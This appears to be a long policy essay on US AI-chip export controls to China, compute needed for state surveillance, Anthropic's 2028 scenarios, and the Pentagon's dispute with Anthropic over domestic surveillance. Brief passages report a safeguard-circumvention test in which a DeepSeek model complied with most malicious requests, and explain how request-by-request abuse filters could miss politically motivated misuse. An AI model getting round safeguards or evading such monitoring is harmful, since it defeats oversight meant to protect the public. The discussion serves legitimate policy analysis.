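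Nvidia planned to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200 chips by mid-February, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). By May the United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

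By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. Chinese companies held off buying after it gave them guidance. It was reportedly worried that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities, because they had to pass through the United States on the way, and it wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers' sales. In July, according to The Information, Chinese officials told several companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference where possible.

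This division of labour matters because surveillance mostly needs inference. Beijing appears to think that Chinese chips are good enough for running models and that the H200 is worth importing mainly for training them. People familiar with the buyers told Reuters much the same in December 2025. If they are right, the H200 licences affected the quality of China's models more than the number of people its police could monitor with them.

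The latest delivery figures are hard to reconcile. On 6 November CNA carried a Reuters report, citing unnamed sources, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, for the three months to 25 October. CNA's prices imply that a buyer in China paid around $37,000 per chip a year ago, including the rest of the server. Even at half that price, 600,000 chips would cost about $11 billion.

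Kessler had said in July that very few had reached even Hong Kong, so most of the 600,000 must have arrived after that. Perhaps Nvidia or a distributor still owned them and had not recorded a sale, or perhaps the estimate is too high. Either way, Chinese companies were probably using tens of thousands of the chips by November, plus whatever smugglers had brought in. Fifty thousand H200s would have increased China's total compute by about 3%.

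On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. The company did not explain why. Its announcement did not cover the graphics cards that need no licence.

Trump has not ruled out further sales. On 20 November he said he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would be content if it got none. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he had also suggested that week that the United States might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once Blackwell was no longer the most advanced. Such a policy would keep the chips China could buy a few years behind, but would not limit how many it could have.

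### The case for selling

Huang argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would benefit their Chinese competitors. David Sacks, who led the White House's AI policy, made a similar argument for selling the H200. He said that if Chinese companies could buy good American chips, they would buy fewer from Huawei, which would then have less money and less reason to catch up. Nvidia had a lot to gain from this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong.

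The strongest evidence for selling Nvidia chips to China concerns software. Engineers have spent many years writing and improving programs for Nvidia's chips, and Huawei's equivalent is much less mature. Epoch AI suggests this could change if controls force Chinese AI developers to work on Huawei chips, because they would find the faults and help to fix them. Better software would attract more developers, who would find more faults. Selling Nvidia chips to Chinese developers would slow this process.

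However, Huawei doesn't seem to be short of customers. McGuire says it cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so selling a few hundred thousand H200s to Alibaba would probably let another company buy the Huawei chips that Alibaba didn't need. Huawei's production depends on memory and lithography, which American chip sales don't affect. Beijing can also protect its own industry while allowing imports. One proposal that Chinese officials considered would have required companies to buy a certain number of Chinese chips with every H200.

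McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that chips were "the one thing holding China back in AI", according to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*. He calculated that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. That seems right for sales on that scale, but actual sales were far smaller, and too small to test either side's predictions.

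### From a gap to a delay

A lead in chips is supposed to delay an authoritarian state, and a simple formula gives an idea of how long. Suppose the United States has just enough compute for some task, and China has one twenty-fifth as much. If better software and hardware reduce the cost of the task by a constant factor each year, China can do it once the cost has fallen 25-fold:

delay in years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

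With costs falling tenfold a year, as Patel assumes, the delay is ln(25) ÷ ln(10), or 1.4 years. With a fivefold fall it is exactly 2 years. The table also includes two slower rates mentioned earlier, threefold for more efficient models and software alone and 1.7-fold for the least capable models:

| Gap in compute | Tenfold fall | Fivefold fall | Threefold fall | 1.7-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
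| 7 to 1 (chips in place) | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 25 to 1 (Huawei and Nvidia, 2026) | 1.4 years | 2.0 years | 2.9 years | 6.1 years |
| 100 to 1 (with Chinese memory only, 2028) | 2.0 years | 2.9 years | 4.2 years | 8.7 years |

The delay grows much more slowly than the compute gap. If costs fall fivefold a year, doubling the gap adds only about five months, whether it starts at 7 to 1 or 100 to 1. How fast costs fall matters at least as much as the size of the gap, and export controls have little influence over that rate.

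These delays can be underestimates, because part of the fall in cost comes from better chips that China isn't allowed to buy. For that reason, the threefold column is usually a better guide to China's position than the tenfold one. The delays can also be overestimates, because China's own stock of chips is growing. If that stock doubles every year while software cuts the compute needed threefold, China's capacity for the task grows sixfold a year, and a 25-fold gap takes 1.8 years to overcome rather than 2.9.

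The formula gives the time until China can do what the United States can do today, not the time until China catches up, because the United States will have moved on to harder tasks by then. A delay that recurs with each American advance could be decisive in a military contest, but a ruler who wants to monitor his citizens only needs a system that works.

The most serious problem is that the formula assumes both countries devote the same share of their chips to the task. An authoritarian government can give the police priority when chips are scarce. The delay for each kind of surveillance therefore depends on how many chips it needs and how many the government is willing to set aside, not on how many the United States has. By the earlier estimate, processing every phone call in China would take about 31,000 H100s, or 2% of the country's compute, so the delay is zero. If the figure of 600,000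 is right, the H200s that Beijing was leaving unused in Hong Kong in November 2026 numbered nearly twenty times the chips needed for this.

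## Anthropic's 2028 scenarios and other papers that argue from the compute gap

Policy papers that urge the United States to protect its lead in chips rarely estimate how many chips surveillance takes. They argue more broadly that the lead protects freedom, and they list less repression as one of its benefits. Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, links the lead to less repression most directly. Two think-tank papers use similar reasoning to support other policies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls for democracies to build data centres faster. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, recommends supplying American computing power to friendly countries.

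### Anthropic's premises

Anthropic argues, as Amodei did in his January essay, that the need for human enforcers has always limited authoritarian rule and that powerful AI could remove this limit. It adds that the political systems in which companies build the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms for using it. In its view, where companies build that AI depends on compute, because most past improvement in models came from using more of it. It also claims that China's developers have stayed close only by exploiting gaps in American policy. If the United States and its allies close those gaps now, Anthropic thinks they may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when it expects "transformative" AI to have arrived.

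It cites Xinjiang for the first premise, saying AI enabled repression there on a scale humans alone could not achieve. But the police platform there kept 200,000 officials busy and ran largely on simple rules. Xinjiang is therefore weaker evidence that software can replace enforcers than that it makes them more productive.

The premise about norms has the least support. Chinese developers already follow a national standard that makes their models refuse political questions, and better American models have not changed that. Anthropic suggests that frontier systems shaped by democratic values would make it harder for authoritarian states to violate people's rights. That could work when a government depends on an American company's service, since the company can refuse requests and ban accounts, as OpenAI has done. Those controls wouldn't affect a police force that runs Qwen or DeepSeek on its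 own machines.

### The two scenarios

In the first scenario, the United States has tightened its controls by 2028 and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. American AI runs much of the world economy, and Chinese AI companies have few foreign customers outside a small group of autocracies. The lead also attracts allies and talented researchers, who help extend it.

In the second scenario, Washington has loosened its controls or left the gaps in them open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing has put them to use faster than its rivals. Chinese hackers have got further into American infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, and offer models that are cheap and good enough.

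Neither scenario describes surveillance inside China. Anthropic's introduction warns of "automated repression at scale" if China catches up, but the second scenario covers the economy, the military, hacking and foreign markets. The first mentions repression only in the claim about models with democratic values. The paper therefore doesn't show how a dissident in China would be better off in the first scenario than in the second.

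By Anthropic's own figures, the difference might be small. If American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, China's best models will be about as good as the American ones of 2026 or 2027. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners. The model, which Anthropic describes as a wake-up call, can find and combine software vulnerabilities without human help. So even in the favourable scenario, Chinese police could have models at around the level of Mythos Preview, far beyond the DeepSeek systems they were testing in 2025.

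Anthropic's scenarios leave out other combinations. Chinese developers might stay close despite tight controls. Or the United States might have a commanding lead while Chinese police have all the computing power they can use. The second seems likely for monitoring phone calls and text, and for face recognition, because these need few chips.

Anthropic recommends three kinds of policy. The first is to stop chip smuggling, the use of foreign data centres, and sales of chipmaking equipment that current rules allow. The second is to punish distillation, which Chinese developers carry out through thousands of fake accounts. The third is to promote exports of American AI.

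The House of Representatives had already passed a bill on rented computing power in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic published its paper in May. Renting was a large business by then. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted technology through foreign cloud services. Tencent had agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese provider.

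None of the three recommendations is specifically about surveillance. They include neither restrictions on companies that equip Chinese police nor help for people trying to avoid monitoring. They could affect repression only through the lead in AI.

### How large the lead is

Anthropic writes that with stronger restrictions the United States would have access to roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. It credits this figure to an unnamed "one study" and does not say whether it covers installed chips or chips added in a year. Published estimates vary widely depending on what they count. The highest come from the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

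| What the estimate compares | US advantage |
|---|---|
| Location of advanced AI clusters, 2025 (Phillips-Robins and colleagues) | about 5 to 1 |
| Chips in place, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | about 7 to 1 |
| Output of Nvidia and Huawei, 2026 (McGuire) | 25 to 1 |
| Compute made in 2026, with no exports to China or smuggling (IFP) | 21 to 1 up to 49 to 1 |
| The same, with unlimited H200 exports (IFP) | 6.7 to 1 down to 1.2 to 1 |

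IFP's first range is wide because Nvidia's newest chips can do very fast 4-bit arithmetic, which Huawei's can't, and it is unclear how much AI developers will use it.

A figure of 11 is plausible for chips in place at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the United States began the year with about 10.8 million H100-equivalents and China with 1.5 million. Suppose the United States gets 72% of the 23 million that Nvidia ships in 2026, its usual share of the world's compute, and China gets only the 0.9 million that Huawei makes:

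(10.8 + 16.6) ÷ (1.5 + 0.9) ≈ 11

The unnamed study may have calculated its figure differently. This version leaves out Google's chips, which would raise the ratio, and the chips China smuggles or rents, which would lower it. Smuggling could change the ratio substantially. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Senate in June 2026 that one independent analysis put smuggled chips at about a third of China's total compute. His testimony (Feith 2026, in *AI and the American Dream*) gives the range as 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

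An 11-fold gap in compute could in theory produce the lead Anthropic wants. CNAS cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, an 11-fold gap is about three and a half halvings, or 28 months, and a 7-fold gap is 2.8 halvings, or 22 months.

The actual lag is much shorter. According to AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up*, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute testified that Chinese models are generally thought to be about seven months behind. That is shorter than one halving period, so Chinese developers are doing about as well as if they had more than half of America's compute. Something other than the national stock of chips must explain most of their performance.

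Anthropic credits smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation for how closely China follows the US in AI. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, agrees that these help but thinks they are only part of the explanation. His testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), describes Chinese techniques for getting more out of each chip, such as activating only part of a model for each token or storing its parameters less precisely. He says American researchers recognise some of this work as real innovation. Closing the gaps in policy would push China's lag towards two years if Anthropic is right, but would lengthen it by less if Chan is right, because Chinese developers would still have those techniques.

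National compute totals are also a poor guide to training, because a single model has so far needed only a small part of them. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the training of GPT-4 at about 25,000 chips but cites forecasts that a training run could need millions by 2030. China could easily supply 25,000 chips, but millions might be more than it has in total. The compute gap may therefore restrict China's best models more in future than it has so far, which would support Anthropic's argument.

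Chinese developers already complain about shortages of compute. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. A developer short of compute may still be able to train a good model but struggle to serve it to many customers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly distinguished model quality from capacity, predicting that Chinese models would match American ones within the year while the United States kept far more capacity. That distinction holds, although Chinese models were still some months behind in spring 2026.

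### From a lead to less repression

Anthropic describes the competition as having four fronts: how good a country's models are, how well its own institutions adopt them, how widely the world uses them, and how stable the country remains as AI changes its economy. It ranks model quality first, but warns that China could make up for weaker models by putting near-frontier AI into its economy and security agencies faster than democracies do.

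This concession matters because slow adoption could cancel even a 24-month lead, the longest that Anthropic hopes for. Suppose American developers reach a new ability in January 2028 and Chinese developers reach it 24 months later. If American agencies need three years to put it to use and Chinese agencies need six months, Chinese agencies will be using it in July 2030, and American agencies in January 2031.

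The lead matters even less for surveillance, because Chinese police are trying to stay ahead of Chinese citizens, not American police. Most of those citizens have no more computing power than a phone, and a two-year American lead in AI models doesn't make Chinese models any worse at reading their messages.

A lead could still reduce repression in China indirectly, though only temporarily. If replacing human enforcers takes frontier AI, delaying China's access to it prolongs the time in which soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. A general shortage of chips might also leave fewer for the most demanding projects, such as having AI watch every camera.

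Existing controls can't single out the police for exclusion either. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that American officials cannot feasibly control who uses exported chips or for what, so some chips would help military users who aren't allowed to buy them. The same must be true of the police. A government worried about surveillance therefore has to restrict China's total supply, and the police would probably be the last customers to feel the shortage.

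The Entity List is the tool designed for the purpose. Feith reports that new listings in 2026 are on course to be the fewest in a decade. He wants many more, but the candidates he names are a maker of chipmaking machines, its front companies, and factories that produce chips for Huawei. He opened his testimony by warning about "personalized state power", a government's ability to track and coerce particular people through their voice, movements, purchases and friendships. Like Anthropic, he warns about surveillance but mainly proposes ways to keep ahead in AI.

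### Exports, military power and bargaining

A chip lead may do more to limit China's exports of surveillance technology, because while chips are scarce, every Huawei server installed abroad leaves one fewer for companies in China. Anthropic argues that China's surveillance exports have helped autocrats elsewhere suppress dissent. In its second scenario, China can send its own chips abroad because American ones, whether licensed, smuggled or rented, meet demand at home. IFP similarly argues that if the United States sold China more H200s than it needed, Chinese cloud companies could use the surplus to serve foreign customers.

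This applies to data centres rather than to surveillance technology in general. Cameras with built-in recognition need little computing power, and a foreign police force can download a Chinese model for free. Chan notes that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. If China couldn't deliver, some buyers might also turn to American suppliers, who wouldn't necessarily be more careful about how the police used the equipment.

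The case for a lead is stronger when the aim is to prevent military dominance, because military strength depends on what the other side has. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. Even a lead of a few months can help defenders against hacking. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If Chinese hackers get a comparable model seven months later, those bugs will already be fixed for users who have installed the updates.

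Military strength also affects whether a dictatorship can become permanent, because a China that could overpower every other state would have no foreign rivals to fear. Anthropic's paper is more persuasive about preventing that outcome than about policing. But this means the compute lead protects people outside China much more than people inside it.

The last possible use of a lead is bargaining. Anthropic expects a large advantage to give the United States leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, but does not list human rights. When the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, it asked for a 25% fee in return.

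To use chips as leverage, Washington also has to be willing to supply some, which shrinks its lead. And China can put pressure on the United States too. Feith describes a rule, briefly in force in 2025, that automatically extended restrictions to any company at least half-owned by one on the Entity List. The administration shelved it after Beijing threatened to retaliate. One source of Chinese strength is the country's dominance in processing critical minerals, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues call for joint investment to overcome.

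### How Carnegie and CNAS use the argument

*The Compute Coalition* gives a better account of why AI could make authoritarian rule more secure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that such regimes have long been constrained by their need for skilled workers, who drive economic growth but may demand political rights, and for an effective army, which may become a rival centre of power. AI could reduce the need for both, and cheaper surveillance would make the remaining opposition easier to suppress. The account covers economic dependence as well as obedience, so it doesn't rely on the doubtful idea that enforcers' consciences have held dictators back.

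Their recommendations, however, are about electricity. They modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that avoiding delays matters more than the price of power. A year's delay costs an American project about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million. A typical project takes about 22 months from approval to operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. They therefore want democracies to speed up permits and grid connections.

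That would increase the compute gap without taking any chips away from China. Doubling the compute in democracies doubles the ratio, but Chinese police can still monitor as many people as before. Export controls at least target China's side of the ratio. Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that democracies cannot indefinitely stop authoritarian states from developing powerful AI, and they note that China has enough land and electricity for every chip it can plausibly make.

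They do suggest one way success abroad could affect politics at home. If democracies fall behind, authoritarian governments can claim that their own system works better. This resembles Caplan's account of how communist elites lost faith, but he thought the comparison between systems did much less damage to prosperous authoritarian regimes such as today's China.

CNAS makes the argument more briefly. It wants to keep China from getting compute that would give it a military or strategic advantage or "strengthen authoritarian regimes". The rest of its strategy is to persuade other countries to rely on the United States. American companies would keep the most powerful computing clusters at home or with close allies and provide partners with "subfrontier" compute.

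A state can have enough compute for mass surveillance without being at the frontier. CNAS wants the United States to continue its partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, neither of which is a democracy. Under the 2025 agreement with the United States, the UAE could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Most would presumably serve commercial customers. But if the earlier estimate for China is scaled down to the UAE's roughly 10 million people, a little over 200 H100s could process all their phone calls. CNAS proposes safeguards to keep the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in compute, but these would not prevent such surveillance.

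Phillips-Robins and colleagues are more cautious about the Gulf. They warn that its governments have close ties to China and want to use AI for surveillance and social control. They also note that Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026. Yet their model, before adjusting for the war, ranks the UAE as the best place to build data centres because building there is fastest. A policy that measures success by China's share of the world's compute could therefore strengthen other autocracies.

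### Whether China is in the same race

All these papers assume that having the most capable models matters most. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are mostly trying to spread AI through factories, hospitals, schools and public services, although some Chinese companies talk about building AGI. Chan thinks this is partly a response to scarcity. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

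If he is right, the United States could win the contest it cares about without preventing what Beijing is trying to do. Surveillance fits the Chinese strategy well because it means using adequate models in many places. So does putting AI into machines, which would matter to a regime that wanted to replace police officers. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. That is far too few to police a country, but it suggests that China's manufacturers have an advantage in making robots that controls on AI chips would not remove.

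Supporters of a chip lead can reply that running models for a billion people also takes a lot of compute, so shortages slow adoption as well as research. They can add that Beijing's priorities may change, since a government content with factory robots today might badly want a frontier model after seeing what one can do to its computer networks. Both replies are reasonable, but the first is weak for the kinds of surveillance that need little compute, and the second concerns military security.

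The language of a race can also affect what governments do. According to AEI, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told Congress that whoever fields the best AI on the best infrastructure will probably win the 21st century. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line. But the company also says that an "overwhelming" American advantage would deter aggression and that decisions made this year will determine the future of AI. An official in Beijing who read this would have good reason to put more money into chips and to suspect that American safety proposals were meant to keep China behind.

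### Self-sufficiency and safety

Many critics say that export controls push China to make its own chips. Chan accepts that the controls have slowed Chinese AI for now, but thinks they may speed up China's chip industry in the long run. The first shock he identifies was the restrictions on Huawei and on lithography machines under the first Trump administration, and the second was the wider controls of 2022 and 2023. Before 2023, Nvidia held at least 90% of China's AI chip market. In 2025, Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of it.

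Feith answers that China came to lead in solar panels, batteries, electric cars and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance is older than the restrictions on chips. This shows that China would have pursued self-reliance anyway, but the controls may still have made it try harder, since a government can pursue a goal for decades before a shock makes it urgent.

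A better reply is that the controls may well have made China try harder while leaving it with fewer good chips than it would otherwise have had. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* points out that China would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which is used to make the most advanced chips, in 2019 if the Netherlands had not blocked the sale. China would probably have bought many more since. Chan himself reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built only a prototype and that a commercial machine is probably years away. The 41% share is consistent with this reply, since a domestic industry's share rises when its main competitor is shut out, even if the industry can't meet demand.

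The two sides also disagree about safety. Anthropic argues that when Chinese and American developers are close, companies release models sooner and governments hesitate to regulate them, so a large lead would give everyone more time to be careful. Phillips-Robins and colleagues agree, and add that authoritarian governments are prone to disasters because people hide bad news from their superiors, citing Chernobyl as an example.

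American companies would still have reasons to hurry if they had a lead over China, because they compete with each other. The lead might also make Chinese developers less careful, since companies trying to catch up are under the most pressure to avoid delays. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results from safety tests as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

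Anthropic treats this as a reason to stay ahead, but Chan sees similar findings as a reason to talk to China. He argues that an attacker could split the work between American and Chinese models and exploit the weaker safeguards, whichever country leads. He suggests common safety protocols and channels for reporting suspicious use. Anthropic also supports talks between experts, and expects them to go better if the United States negotiates from strength. That may be true when the other government wants access to better chips, but a government that thinks its rival intends to stay ahead forever has less to gain from an agreement. There isn't enough experience of such talks to settle the question.

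### Who gains from each policy

Anthropic would benefit from nearly everything it recommends. Curbing distillation would make it harder for Chinese competitors to copy what it spent heavily to develop, and promoting American AI abroad would bring it customers. Anthropic also needs enormous amounts of compute, and IFP points out that when supply is tight, making H200s for China uses memory and manufacturing capacity that could have gone into newer chips for the United States and its allies. None of this makes the argument wrong, but Anthropic had little commercial reason to look for weaknesses in it.

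Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which has an interest in selling more chips, told Dwarkesh Patel on his podcast that China already has enough compute to build frontier AI. According to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, when Patel raised the shortage of advanced chips, Huang answered that AI is a "parallel computing problem", so China could use more of the weaker chips. On another occasion he called China "very, very close" to the United States. Epoch AI disagrees, partly because China's leading developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

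The evidence favours Epoch AI on frontier models. Huang's claim is much closer to the truth for face recognition and for monitoring phone calls and social media, because China had enough compute for those uses before Nvidia sold it any H200s.

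## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over domestic surveillance

The use of AI to monitor Americans became a public issue in early 2026, when Anthropic fell out with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, over whether the military could use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. The United States has far more chips than China, but papers that argue from the compute gap treat surveillance mainly as something China would do if it had more.

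### The two limits Anthropic kept

The fullest public account of the negotiations is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin based largely on facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms allowed them to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into the model.

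In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the limits on autonomous killing and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

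Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems, if it didn't agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make the company provide its services without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

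On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal notice arrived on 4 March. Yet that same day Emil Michael, the Department's chief negotiator, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

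The undisputed facts don't include any plan to put Americans under mass surveillance, and the best evidence of what the Pentagon wanted is second-hand. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) cites a report in The Atlantic that the Pentagon hoped to have Claude analyse data that could include Americans' movements, card payments and Google searches. In Patel's summary, the Pentagon answered that mass surveillance is already illegal, so Anthropic's limit was unnecessary.

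### How much surveillance is lawful

That answer protects people only as far as the law does. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches, so the police usually need a warrant to read someone's private papers. But in the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that people give up this protection for records they share with a company, such as bank statements and the phone numbers they dial, a rule known as the third-party doctrine.

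Patel overstates the third-party doctrine when he says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it leaves people with no Fourth Amendment protection for anything they share with a bank, phone carrier, internet provider or email provider. In 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of phone location records, and a federal appeals court has protected the contents of emails. But those cases were about the government forcing a company to hand over data. Agencies can also buy data in bulk from commercial brokers, and some have taken the view that the 2018 ruling doesn't apply to these purchases. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to restrict them, but the Senate never voted on it.

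Until recently the government couldn't do much with this amount of data, because people had to read it. Suppose an agency buys enough records to fill 2,000 tokens a day, about three pages, for each of 340 million Americans. If an analyst spent five minutes on each file, the agency would need 3.5 million analysts working eight hours a day to read them all. The files contain 6.8 times as much text as the billion daily social media posts in the earlier example, so Llama 3.1 8B, the small open-weight model used there, could read them all each day with about 320 H100s.

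The model would make many mistakes, and officers would still have to follow up on whatever it flagged. But the shortage of human readers protected Americans where the law didn't, and 320 chips is very few for the United States.

Governments also stretch the law in secret. Patel recalls that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Department, collected nearly every phone record in America under a law that allowed it to obtain records "relevant" to an investigation. The agency reasoned that all the records were relevant because some might turn out to be useful. The public learned of the programme only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. A contract that allows "all lawful purposes" would allow whatever the government's lawyers had privately decided was lawful.

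### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department on the day of Hegseth's deadline. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, described it in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a post on Windows on Theory that gives his own opinions and not the company's. He says the two sides explicitly agreed that the Department would not use OpenAI's models for domestic mass surveillance, including by analysing commercially available data about Americans. The contract also prohibits using the models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. For now, OpenAI will not work with the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, and its leaders have promised to announce any change.

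If Barak is right, the Department accepted much the same limits from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic. This may be because OpenAI's terms describe what both sides think the law already forbids, while Anthropic wanted limits that would apply whatever the law allowed. Personal hostility may also have played a part. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor that had just replaced Anthropic.

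Barak thinks the agreement's wording matters less than whether OpenAI can detect abuse. The agreement lets the company run its own safeguards and have engineers on site, whereas Anthropic could only rely on the Department's promise. He argues that the safeguards don't have to be perfect, because mass surveillance involves so many requests. If a filter flagged only one improper request in a thousand, it would still flag about a thousand from a programme that made a million.

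But one of Barak's own examples suggests that this might not work. He imagines a tax agency staffed by AI whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each audit looks normal, so neither an AI system that sees only one case nor a filter that checks requests one at a time could detect the political motive. OpenAI would have to look for patterns across many requests, inside classified systems that outsiders can't inspect. Barak accepts that it's too early to declare victory.

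The agreement would have gaps even if it were fully enforced. Barak notes that it does not rule out mass surveillance of foreigners. It also does not apply to the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security or the immigration police, which deal more with people inside the United States than the military does.

### Whether a supplier should have a veto

The Department had a reasonable case for refusing Anthropic's terms. Phrases such as "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapon" are vague, and a military can't depend on a supplier that might dispute their meaning during a war. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

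Patel, who sides with Anthropic, says he would probably have turned the deal down too if he had been Defense Secretary. He compares it to a hypothetical deal in which Elon Musk sells the military access to Starlink satellites but reserves the right to cut it off if he decides that Congress hasn't authorised a war. Most people who approve of Anthropic's limits would probably be less comfortable with Musk's.

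In his essay "Anthropic and Alignment", Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery notes that Amodei and others compare AI to nuclear weapons when they ask for export controls. Patel quotes Thompson as saying that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company".

This argument is more convincing as a prediction than as a justification. It also identifies a real inconsistency, because a company can't easily tell the government that its product is decisive for national security and then expect to be treated as an ordinary supplier. Patel replies that AI is more like industrialisation than a bomb. Governments dealt with the dangers of industry by banning particular uses rather than taking control of every factory. He adds that several other companies could have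 supplied the Department, so it had no need to coerce Anthropic.

The Department had a much stronger case for refusing the contract than for what it did next. As Lawfare puts it, the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". The Department could argue that dropping Anthropic wasn't enough, because other contractors might build Claude into the systems they sell to the military. That would justify keeping Claude out of military products, but not barring a company that makes army boots from using Claude in its accounts department.

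### Two courts, two answers

The Department relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against military needs during a war. The court upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

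| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is bad intent required? | Yes | No |
| Why the Department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Permanent injunction | Designation stands |

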